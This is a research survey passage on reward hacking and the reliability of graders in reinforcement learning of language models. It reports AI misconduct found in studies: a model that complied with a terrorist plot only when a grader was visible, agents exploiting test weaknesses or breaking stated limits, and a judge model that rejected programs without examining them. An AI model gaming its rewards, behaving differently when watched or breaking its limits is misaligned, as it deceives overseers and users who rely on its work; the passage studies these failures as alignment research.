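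The model appeared aligned when no grader was visible and misbehaviour earned no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond its task. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to comply by announcing a grade and making a grader visible. This makes the fault hard to detect, and Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment tests would hardly reveal it. OpenAI saw similar behaviour in its experiments with o3, in which a model's honesty depended on what it believed its graders rewarded.

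The study suggests that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. Its results don't support a much stronger claim. All 80 environments were chosen for their flaws, so the results don't show how many faulty tests it would take to produce the same effect in an otherwise sound run.

If such misconduct stays within graded tasks, the type of grader may affect what misconduct a policy learns. Astral Codex Ten attributes a view like this to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. On this account, a model can hack an automated grader outright, but it can only flatter or subtly influence a grader that applies a rubric. It then treats people like rubric graders, so its misbehaviour towards them is subtler. Developers who replace judges with tests might therefore get less sycophancy and more outright cheating.

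Finished models differ widely in how often they exploit a score. The security company Gray Swan (2026) began publishing rates for current models in December. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

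These percentages depend heavily on the scenarios. The Center for AI Safety publishes a similar measure called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on that test, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. Grok reached 78% and Gemini 75%. Both measures put Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that cheat least and Grok and Gemini models among those that cheat most, but the rates differ widely. Neither measure isolates the effect of frozen tests, since the models also differ in size, other training and safeguards.

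On *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, telling agents not to exploit the planted weakness generally made exploitation less common but did not eliminate it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, exploitation rose from 47.7% of runs without a warning to 59.8% with a general one. When the instructions expressly forbade opening the relevant files, the rate was still 16.3%.

How often a model hacks its reward also depends on whether it can finish the task honestly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark, in which an agent can complete each task honestly or by breaking a limit stated in its instructions. In a security exercise that it could solve within the permitted area, Beam never left that area in five attempts. When it could finish only by leaving, it left in four of five. In 6 of 44 attempts, it also accepted an insecure fix that passed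 the tests. These counts are small, and a model that breaks the limit 30% of the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of never doing so in five attempts. Still, the difference between zero and four suggests why tests that reject correct work can be harmful. If every honest solution fails, training can reinforce only the attempts that get round the tests.

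## Whether a grader can check what it could not do itself

Many tasks given to language models have no tests or answer key. The grader is then usually another language model, and as the policy improves, it may eventually do the task better than the grader could. Training stays useful after that point only if the grader can still recognise good work.

### Three abilities in grading

Stating a criterion, producing work that meets it, and checking whether work meets it are separate abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. An editor who reads no Hungarian can ask for a faithful translation of a Hungarian novel, but she can't produce one or tell whether she has received one. A reader who could never write a sonnet can check whether its rhymes follow the required pattern. Most English speakers hear that "a red big ball" is wrong, but few could state the rule it breaks.

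During training, a grader only needs to be able to tell whether an output meets the criterion. If it can't, someone has to rewrite the criterion into one it can apply. A Hungarian speaker could give the editor a list of details from the first chapter, such as that the letter arrives on a Tuesday and the aunt burns it unopened. The editor could then look for those details in the English text. But only someone who understands the original can write the list, and a translation may contain every detail on it and still read badly.

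### Judges marking questions they can't answer

If a judge checks an answer by working out its own, it will struggle with questions it can't solve. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025) with 160 business and finance questions and 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Financial professionals wrote the business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour per question. Six language models answered all 200 questions, human experts marked the 1,200 responses, and five of the models then served as judges.

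The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If judge and experts agree on 80% of verdicts and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.6. GPT-4o, the strongest of the judges on the finance questions, had these scores when it had to pick the correct response from a pair:

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
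|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The bottom row shows that when GPT-4o had the right answers to the questions it had failed, it marked the responses to them well. It had mostly lacked the solutions. The questions a model fails are also the harder ones, but this result makes it unlikely that their responses are simply harder to mark. Phi 4, a judge with 14 billion parameters, did slightly worse than chance on the pairs whose questions it had failed, and reached 0.75 with an expert's answer.

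A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B had answered 46% of the finance questions correctly and GPT-4o 68%, but with expert references Qwen could grade the same responses better than GPT-4o did without them. Answers written by a model also helped as references, though someone had to confirm that they were right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers raised the judges' average κ from 0.46 without a reference to 0.61, and the experts' answers raised it to 0.69.

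For questions with a definite answer, then, a judge's ability to recognise a correct response depends heavily on its ability to produce one, unless it is given the answer. A frozen judge's verdicts would therefore be least informative on questions that the policy has learned to solve and the judge has not. The judges in this study are old, and newer ones would answer more of the questions correctly, but there is little reason to think they would reliably grade the questions they still could not answer.

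### What a weaker judge can save

Engineers can still use such a judge to estimate a policy's accuracy with fewer human labels. They have people label some outputs, run the judge on far more, and use the human labels to correct the judge's average. With unlimited judge verdicts, they need only $1-\rho^2$ times as many human labels for the same precision as they would without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth.

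Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the policy it evaluates. A simple case shows where the half comes from. Let a share $q$ of the policy's answers be wrong. A judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the policy's answers must itself err on a share of at least $q$. The most useful way to do so is to catch every wrong answer and also reject an equal number of correct ones, which gives

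$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2q}{2(1-q)} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

(This excludes judges so reliably wrong that one could reverse their verdicts.) If the policy is right 95% of the time, $\rho^2$ is 0.47 and 526 human labels can replace 1,000. If a judge has the same accuracy but catches only half of the wrong answers, $\rho^2$ is 0.22 and engineers need 776 labels.

The theorem concerns measurement and doesn't limit what training can achieve, since training against a judge with random errors can produce a policy more accurate than the judge. But it matters for checking whether a frozen judge still works, which takes trustworthy labels on new outputs. A judge that is less accurate than the policy can't replace many of those labels.

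Ranking models is easier than measuring their accuracy. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a weak judge can reveal the true order of several models under mild assumptions if it only passes or fails answers, but that the order is no longer identifiable once the judge has three or more possible scores. The pass-or-fail case resembles a noisy checker, which passes answers from a model that is right with probability $c$ at a rate of $f + (1-f-m)\,c$. This rate rises with $c$ as long as the error rates $f$ and $m$ are the same for every model and add up to less than 1. Equal error rates are a poor assumption for a policy in training, because it can learn to write the kinds of wrong answer that the judge passes most often.

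### When checking is easier than doing

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model can gain from checking its own work. The model writes many answers, scores them, and keeps or favours those with high scores. The resulting rise in accuracy is the generation–verification gap. If checking raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gap is 20 points. The gap is zero if the model passes its correct and wrong answers equally often.

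They found that a version of this gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, but it depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions there was practically no gap, presumably because checking who won a battle requires the same knowledge as answering. On Sudoku, only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions, even though anyone can check a finished grid, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be beyond a particular checker. When a model repeatedly trained on its own filtered answers, the gap shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds.

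Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied whether a grader can judge harder problems than the ones people have marked for it. They trained reward models on the three easiest levels of a five-level mathematics dataset and used them on the two hardest. The reward models generalized to the hard problems better than models trained to write solutions did. With human supervision on easy problems only, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 34.0% on a standard test covering all levels, and a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when the reward model weighted 1,024 of its solutions. The underlying models had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, so the hard problems, though unlabelled, probably resembled material they were trained on.

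*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that such results combine: coverage, which is whether any sampled output is good, and identifiability, which is whether the grader can tell which one is good. Single attempts by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. A selector that filtered the attempts and compared those that remained in pairs reached 76.4% without seeing the hidden tests. That is 78% of the possible gain over single attempts.

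Sampling more outputs makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but it does not help a grader tell which one is good. If one of 100 possible edits is harmful and nothing indicates which, no amount of sampling helps the grader avoid it, even though almost every edit is good. A weak preference for the better output can still be enough if the grader can repeat the comparison. If each comparison favours the better of two candidates with probability $\tfrac12+\sigma$, a majority of $r$ independent comparisons picks the worse one with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. With candidates from the model Qwen3.6-27B, $\sigma$ was only 0.04, so the bound requires about 940 comparisons to bring the error on one pair below 5%. When the grader could also see more of the project's code, $\sigma$ rose to 0.09, which reduces the requirement to about 185 comparisons. The grader also recovered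 40% of the available gain, up from 24%.

However, the measured values of $\sigma$ are averages, and the bound requires an advantage on every pair. Repeating the comparison does not help when a frozen judge is more likely to prefer the worse candidate. If it does so 60% of the time, a majority vote over many comparisons will almost certainly pick the worse candidate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that a selector with misdirected preferences could lower performance.

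### A trained rubric writer for a small frozen judge

In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a judge weaker than the policy. The judge is a frozen Qwen3-1.7B, and the policy is Qwen3-8B. Given a different prompt, the policy network also writes a rubric for each question. Training alternates between answering and rubric writing every 50 steps. In the answering phase, the judge scores the policy's answers against the current rubrics, and GRPO updates the policy. In the rubric phase, GRPO trains the same network to write better rubrics.

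A good rubric, by their definition, helps the judge to separate a better answer from a worse one. For a question $q$, a rubric $r$, a better answer $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$, the rubric writer's reward is

$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big) + 0.3\,F(r),$$

where $J$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. If a vague rubric leads the judge to score the answers 0.80 and 0.75, it earns 0.335. A sharper one that yields 0.9 and 0.3 earns 0.72.

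The main run treats an answer the policy has just written as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, so no person labels the answers. This assumes that the policy is improving. If it has only become wordier, the reward will favour rubrics that give wordier answers higher scores.

Training made the rubrics more specific, which should help a weak judge. One question asked for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. An untrained Qwen3-8B listed five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer used a correct method to find the maximum, and a judge has to know some mathematics to apply them. The trained rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was "the correct maximum area of 144", which a judge could check by looking for the number. Over 100 test prompts, the share of criteria containing a specific value, such as a number or formula, rose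 from 6.9% to 19.3% with training, and the share that were bare labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%.

For questions with short answers, the rubric writer's prompt suggested a criterion, with a weight of 0.8, stating that the answer is equivalent to a given value, so the rubric writer did not discover this practice by itself. The same prompt also told it not to assume any specific answer. The rubric for the rectangle question already contained the value 144 after 100 training steps. But training seems to have made the practice more common, since the share of criteria with specific values nearly tripled between step 100 and step 1,000.

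Of the three abilities, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied two by writing the criterion and solving the problem. The judge only had to make a comparison, which it could do. With the rubric, it was checking answers against a key that the policy had written.

### Rubric accuracy and policy quality

Li and colleagues scored each grader on *RewardBench 2*, which tests whether a grader prefers correct answers. They scored each policy by its average over twelve benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and writing. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 judges of other sizes and compared the results with those from Skywork-RM-V2, a conventional frozen reward model. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

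| Grader during training | Grader's accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (%) | Policy's average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained rubrics, 0.6B judge | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| Trained rubrics, 1.7B judge (main run) | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Trained rubrics, 4B judge | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| Trained rubrics, 8B judge | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| Trained rubrics, 14B judge | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| Trained rubrics, 32B judge | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics, 1.7B judge | 26.2 | 67.5 |
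| GPT-4.1 rubrics, 1.7B judge | 36.6 | 66.7 |
| Skywork-RM-V2 | 86.4 | 59.7 |

The main run's rubrics were 9.4 points more accurate than GPT-4.1's, and its policy was 2.6 points better. Against the policy trained with Skywork, the lead was 9.6 points. (The abstract of *EvoLM* gives these differences as relative gains of 25.7%, 3.9% and 16%.)

The researchers conclude that the quality of the training signal depends on the rubric's content, not the judge's capability. They suggest that larger judges may cope with vague criteria and so put less pressure on the rubric writer to be precise, but they didn't test this. Across the six judge sizes, rubric accuracy on this benchmark did not predict policy quality (the correlation was about −0.15).

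Accuracy depended on both the rubric and the judge. With the 1.7B judge, trained rubrics raised accuracy by 19.8 points over untrained ones. Giving the same trained rubrics to an 8B Qwen judge added another 16.4 points. But rubrics that suit one small judge don't necessarily suit another. With Mistral-7B, a judge from another developer, the trained rubrics lowered accuracy slightly, from 30.1% to 28.7%, although they helped on a second benchmark.

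### What the small judge contributes

The 0.6B judge is the hardest case to explain. In five of the six sections of *RewardBench 2* (2025), graders pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The judge averaged 26.3% on these sections, barely above chance. It scored 1.4% on the sixth section, Ties, where several answers are correct and the scoring differs.

Its 26.3% on *RewardBench 2* may slightly understate its ability. On JudgeBench, where each question has only two answers, it scored 34.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because it often gave both answers the same score and the researchers counted ties as failures. The *RewardBench 2* score would be too low if ties counted against it there as well. Still, it was by far the worst judge in the experiment, and the policy trained with it came within 1.4 points of the best.

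That 1.4-point gap is doubtful. The 1.7B judge's policy was ahead by 7.4 points on the coding test HumanEval+, 6.2 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6.0 on open-ended writing. On the other nine benchmarks, the 0.6B judge's policy was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so 7.4 points is about 12 problems, and scores ranged from 72.3% to 86.2% with no clear trend by judge size. HumanEval+ also accounts for 2.3 of the 2.6 points by which *EvoLM* beat GPT-4.1's rubrics.

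Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Changing how often the two roles alternate, or which pairs of answers the rubric writer learns from, moved the policy's average by up to 1.5 points, about as much as most of the differences between judges. In one variant, the rubric writer got no reward for format, and by the end only 23% of its rubrics were well formed. That variant's policy still averaged 69.5%, the best result in any of the comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the content of the rubrics drives the improvement.

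The result may instead mean that neither rubric nor judge mattered much for this model on these benchmarks. The comparison lacks two baselines that would help settle this, Qwen3-8B's score before training and its score after training with random rewards. Gains from random rewards are a serious possibility with Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which shares several researchers with *EvoLM*, trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards and raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families usually gained little or nothing. The Qwen model in that study was older, but the result shows how much improvement can come from the training procedure alone. Outside the Qwen family, *EvoLM*'s trained rubrics improved little on untrained ones, adding 0.1 points for OLMo-3-7B and 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

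Even a judge that can't rank good answers might help by giving low scores to answers that are empty, truncated or off topic. This would require little competence and could keep a policy from collapsing.

The deficit under Skywork is too large to be ordinary variation. Li and colleagues call it consistent with overoptimisation, which is plausible, and *RLAR* also found that reward models at the top of a benchmark could train poor policies. But Li and colleagues don't show that quality rose and then fell during the run. The policy lost 38 points on HumanEval+ and only 2 on another test of short Python programs, so part of the drop may reflect how it presented its code. A single comparison also can't show that a weak judge with a good rubric is generally better than a strong reward model.

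### When the embedded answer is wrong

A key written by the policy contains the policy's mistakes. Suppose that Qwen3-8B, asked a hard question, gives the correct value 30% of the time and one particular wrong value 60% of the time. If it writes the key with the same frequencies and the judge applies the key literally, then on a criterion with a weight of 0.8, the correct answer receives 0.24 on average and the wrong one 0.48. Training then reinforces the wrong answer, though it would reinforce the correct one if the frequencies were reversed. Such keys work like a majority vote, strengthening whatever the model already tends to say.

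The margin reward can't reliably correct this, because it treats the newer answer as better without checking it. If the policy has been moving towards the wrong value, a rubric containing that value produces the larger margin. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the embedded answers were wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues found that such errors are common and reduce judges' agreement with experts. They checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15. They also gave their judges references that people had altered to make them wrong. Average agreement with the experts fell to a κ of 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question. A slightly wrong reference is therefore worse than an irrelevant one, because judges follow it. Occasionally a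 judge detected the error and overruled the reference, but this requires the ability to answer the question without help, which the reference was meant to make unnecessary.

In most of their new errors, the judges rejected correct responses, since few responses happened to contain the altered answer. In *EvoLM*, the same network writes both the answers and the key, so wrong answers will often match a wrong key and pass. Separate networks might not differ much, and when the researchers tried two copies of Qwen3-8B, the policy's average was again 69.3%.

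Checking a reply against a rubric reveals less about its quality when the question has no short answer. For a user who described a constant sense of dread, the trained rubric rewarded coping strategies, such as grounding techniques and professional help. A small judge can find those phrases, but their presence is weak evidence that a reply would comfort anyone. On medical questions from HealthBench, the trained rubrics led the 1.7B judge to the same preference as rubrics by human experts in 58.4% of pairs, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and 50% for random guessing.

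### Finished answers and intermediate steps

Bad reasoning can still produce a correct final answer. If a solution contains two sign errors that cancel out, an answer checker passes it, and GRPO then gives every token the same positive advantage, including those that contain the errors. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that engineers can't, in general, derive a grader for individual steps from a reliable checker of finished answers, because a checker that recognises every correct solution may still provide no useful information about which of two partial solutions to continue.

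A combination lock with 20 dials illustrates the difficulty. Testing a complete combination takes a second and shows whether it is right, but gives practically no information about the first dial alone. Someone who has set the first dial correctly and tries a thousand settings of the others will almost certainly find the lock closed every time, just as they would if the first dial were wrong.

In most tasks, there is some evidence of whether a partial answer is promising. If a policy completes one partial proof correctly in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 10 of 100, the first is probably the better start. The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* learned to score partial answers from this kind of evidence. The method needs a policy that sometimes succeeds, and it measures the policy's chances of finishing correctly rather than the soundness of the step, so a mistake that the policy usually notices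 and repairs barely lowers the score.

Where a direct check on steps exists, even a lenient one helps. Suppose it accepts every good step and misses a fraction $\nu$ of the bad ones. Given one of each, a grader that uses this check and guesses when both pass will choose the good step with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{1-\nu}{2}.$$

A check that misses 40% of bad steps is thus right in 80% of comparisons, and repeating it can raise that figure if its misses are independent. The chances of failure then add up over the solution, so a 0.1% chance at each of 50 steps means at most a 5% chance overall. Compilers and proof checkers sometimes provide such checks. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the information about steps came from people who had marked each step on the easy problems.

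### Making a judge prove its rejections

A judge's verdict on a program is easier to trust if it comes with an input on which the program fails. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter to produce such an input. Arbiter receives a programming contest problem and a candidate solution. It can run its own code but has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict, a diagnosis and, if it rejects the program, a short script that generates an input. During training, a separate system checks that this input is legal and compares the program's behaviour on it with that of a reference solution.

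The researchers first tried rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the judge learned to reject programs without examining them. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58% while its reward rose. In the final design, a correct rejection earns 0.05. A working script adds 0.05, a legal input 0.10, an input that breaks the program 0.75, and the right type of failure another 0.05.

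With this reward, Arbiter broke 62.67% of the faulty programs in two test sets, up from 40.61% for the same model with the same tools before training. On a set with both correct and faulty programs, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. It also found inputs that broke a few programs the official tests had accepted, and a rejection backed by such an input doesn't require trusting the judge.

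Failing to find a breaking input doesn't prove that a program is correct, so the judge earns 1.00 for correctly accepting one without having to give evidence. It can therefore earn more by accepting a program that it rates as probably faulty. If it puts the chance of a fault at 75% but can't break the program, rejecting earns at most 0.20, while accepting earns 0.25 on average. On the harder contest problems, about 22% of the programs accepted by a version trained with this reward were faulty. An extra penalty for wrong acceptances reduced that to 19%, but the judge then recognised only 63% of the correct programs instead of 77%, and the researchers left the penalty out.

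Arbiter's feedback helped GPT-OSS-120B revise its programs for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model's expected score was 385 points, above the gold-medal threshold, compared with 335 when it received only the official judge's results under the same submission limit. Arbiter has less than a third as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, but it is built on a newer model and may not be the weaker programmer. The researchers used Arbiter to select and revise programs and didn't train a policy against it. Such training would reward programs whose faults Arbiter can't find, because it accepts those programs without evidence.

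## Whether updating the grader solves the problem

If a policy learns to write programs whose faults its grader can't detect, engineers can collect some of those programs, find the faults by other means and retrain the grader on them. The retrained grader will catch that kind of fault, but the policy may still not end up better, by an independent standard, than one trained with a frozen grader. Researchers can only find out by training policies both ways, and several have done so.

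### Early experiments with frozen reward predictors

The problem appeared before anyone trained large language models this way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward predictor that learned from people's choices between short video clips. New comparisons kept arriving as the agent improved. In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, so the predictor never learned from the behaviour of a better agent, and the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward.

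Ibarz and colleagues (2018) took a reward model that they had updated throughout a successful run on an Atari game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward rose while the game score plummeted. The reward model had worked for the first agent, presumably because fresh labels kept correcting it in the states that agent visited. A grader that worked for one policy while it was being updated may therefore be a poor grader for the next policy.

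These agents began with almost random behaviour, so they had to change much more than a language model that starts from fluent text. The experiments show that a frozen grader can fail, but they give little evidence of how soon it fails with a language model.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) extended Gao's synthetic experiment to four rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion that supplied the preferences. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. They then trained a new proxy on the labels and trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps.

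In the first round, which amounts to training with a frozen reward model, gold reward turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance. Each round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward, but most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

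Gao's formula for staged training predicts a slowdown of this kind. It puts the benefit of $k$ stages at $\beta d\log k$, so the second stage adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. But the agreement is loose, because the formula assumes that each stage continues from the policy's latest weights, and in the best runs the researchers reset the policy to its original weights at the start of every round.

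In the runs where the policy did continue, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, after it had overoptimised twice, even though the reward models were new. When the researchers chose the preference data in the same way but restarted the policy, it improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. A better reward model can only reinforce good answers that the policy still writes, and a policy that has narrowed to a few kinds of bad answer writes few good ones. Starting each round from weights partway between the last round's start and finish helped on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most still didn't recover.

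Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest 1,000 or sampling 1,000 from the whole collection. Part of this advantage comes from quantity, because by the fourth round the pooled reward model had learned from four times as much data as the first one. The other two schedules kept the quantity constant and still did much better than the first round, which is good evidence that fresh outputs help even without more data. The main comparison lacks a frozen reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons collected in advance, which would show how much of the benefit engineers could get without updating the reward model.

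Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy and gold scores, because two reward models can have similar averages but disagree about the highest-scoring answers. This disagreement grew again at large distances in every round, most rapidly in the first. Retraining kept the proxy reliable over a greater distance, but it still became unreliable beyond that.

Their setting favours updating in one respect, because every new label came from the same gold model that measured success, so each round corrected the proxy towards the right target. But human annotators make mistakes and disagree, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that new labels can pull a reward in the wrong direction.

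### Updating the reward model at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, don't wait for the end of a round. Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. On VerifyBench, a test of how well graders check mathematics answers, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a rule-based checker called Math-Verify. Each training step has two stages:

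1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. For each question, the method picks at random one answer that Math-Verify accepts. A language model rewrites this answer so that it reaches a wrong result, and tries again if Math-Verify still accepts it. The reward model then learns, through the usual preference loss, to score the original above the rewrite.

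Math-Verify is a useful source of correct examples because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. Of the 360 answers it accepted on VerifyBench, 345 were right. It also rejected 204 right answers. This would matter more if Math-Verify were the reward, but the method only needs it to supply one good example per question. If Math-Verify accepts none of the answers to a question, the method skips that question in the second stage.

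With the reward model frozen, accuracy on the test set MATH500 fell from about 58% to below 52% from around step 120. At the same time the training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, so the policy had found something that the reward model wrongly accepted. With updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The table gives final results for a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The averages cover five sets of mathematics problems and follow from the scores that Hong and colleagues list for each set. (Their paper prints 38.91 for the frozen reward model and 54.93 before training, which don't match those scores.)

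| Reward | MATH500 (%) | Average of five sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.63 | 54.57 |
| Frozen rule (Math-Verify) | 57.55 | 57.48 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70 | 29.17 |
| Updated reward model | 58.05 | 58.02 |

The frozen reward model's final score of 29.70% suggests that the decline continued well below 52%. A Llama policy showed the same pattern, averaging 24.8% under the frozen reward model and 42.7% under the updated one.

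Updating clearly rescued this reward model, but its advantage over the frozen rule is less clear. Its lead on MATH500 was half a percentage point, or two or three problems out of 500, and when the researchers rounded its scores to 0 or 1, it did slightly worse than the rule on that test. An engineer could have had almost the whole improvement by using Math-Verify, a grader that never changed. The updated model also depends on the rule to stay accurate, since the rule selects the correct examples and checks the wrong ones.

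The reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout the updates. The frozen version had scored 89.4% before the policy learned to exploit it. The benchmark scores were therefore nearly the same, even though only training against the frozen version ruined the policy. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to updates that close loopholes as the policy finds them. A more specific reason may be that the two answers in each training pair share most of their wording but differ in the result, so the reward model can't tell them apart by style and has to rely on the result. If so, more training on such pairs before the run might also have helped, but the researchers didn't test a frozen reward model with that extra training.

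### Revising the whole reward system

Stories and conversations have no reference answers that could supply correct examples. Methods for these tasks usually leave the scoring model's weights unchanged and revise the criteria it applies. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that revising only the criteria is too narrow, because the way a system turns judgements into a reward can also fail. Suppose a policy starts inventing statistics to make its essays more convincing. Adding a criterion for well-supported claims may lower such an essay's average score only slightly, leaving it above that of an essay without invented statistics. A large penalty for each statistic without a source would work better.

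Li and colleagues represent the reward as a small program in which some components score an answer and others combine the scores. Every five training steps, a language-model agent called the designer reads recent answers with their scores and looks for a failure, such as a trick that earns high marks or a group of different answers with identical totals. It then proposes several revised programs. The method runs these and the current program on the same stored answers, and adopts a revision only if it corrects the failure without disturbing the scores of sound answers. The program stays fixed between revisions. Li and colleagues describe no updates to the scoring model, Qwen3.5-27B, which every method in their comparison uses.

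They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on writing and on role play. GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 judged the results, and the quality scores below are averages across the three judges. A separate audit counted outputs that fit predefined patterns of reward hacking.

| Grader | Writing quality | Role-play quality | Hacking rate, writing (%) | Hacking rate, role play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
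| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| RLAIF: one fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| RaR: a fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| RLER: criteria added from current answers | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| OpenRS: criteria from comparing answers | 56.4 | 58.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The audit is more informative than most because the researchers wrote its categories before comparing the methods, applied them without knowing which method had produced an output, and hid them from the designer. To lower its hacking rate, EvoRS therefore had to find the failures in the policy's answers, since it couldn't write penalties from the audit's list. The audit would still miss tricks outside its categories.

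RLER and OpenRS also adapt their criteria during training, and both did slightly worse on role play than the two static rubrics. All four methods left the policy worse at role play than it was before training. Adapting a grader evidently isn't enough to improve the policy, and the result can depend on what is adapted.

Li and colleagues came close to testing freezing directly when they used EvoRS's final reward program, unchanged, from the first step of a new run. Role-play quality was 60.6, five points below the evolving version and about the same as before training, while writing lost 0.7 points. They conclude that even a comprehensive fixed reward can't replace one that evolves. But the run tested only one fixed reward, and that program had been shaped by the faults of a policy late in training. It may have suited a policy early in training badly, as Ibarz's frozen reward model did. A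 grader designed for a whole run might do better.

### A rubric writer that learns from the policy's answers

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (July 2026) trains the model that writes the grading criteria. This rubric writer, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, sees the prompt and the policy's answers and writes weighted yes-or-no questions intended to tell the answers apart. A second, frozen model, the verifier, answers the questions. Training alternates between the rubric writer and the policy.

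If a share $\bar v$ of the answers passes a criterion, the criterion earns the rubric writer

$$\bar v\,(1-\bar v).$$

With eight answers, a criterion earns 0.25 if four of them pass it, 0.11 if one does, and nothing if all eight do. This reward counteracts saturation, but it does not depend on whether the better answers are the ones that pass. Reversing every yes and no would reverse the ranking and leave the reward unchanged. The rubric writer therefore gets a second reward for criteria that also put a fixed set of seven answers per prompt in the right order.

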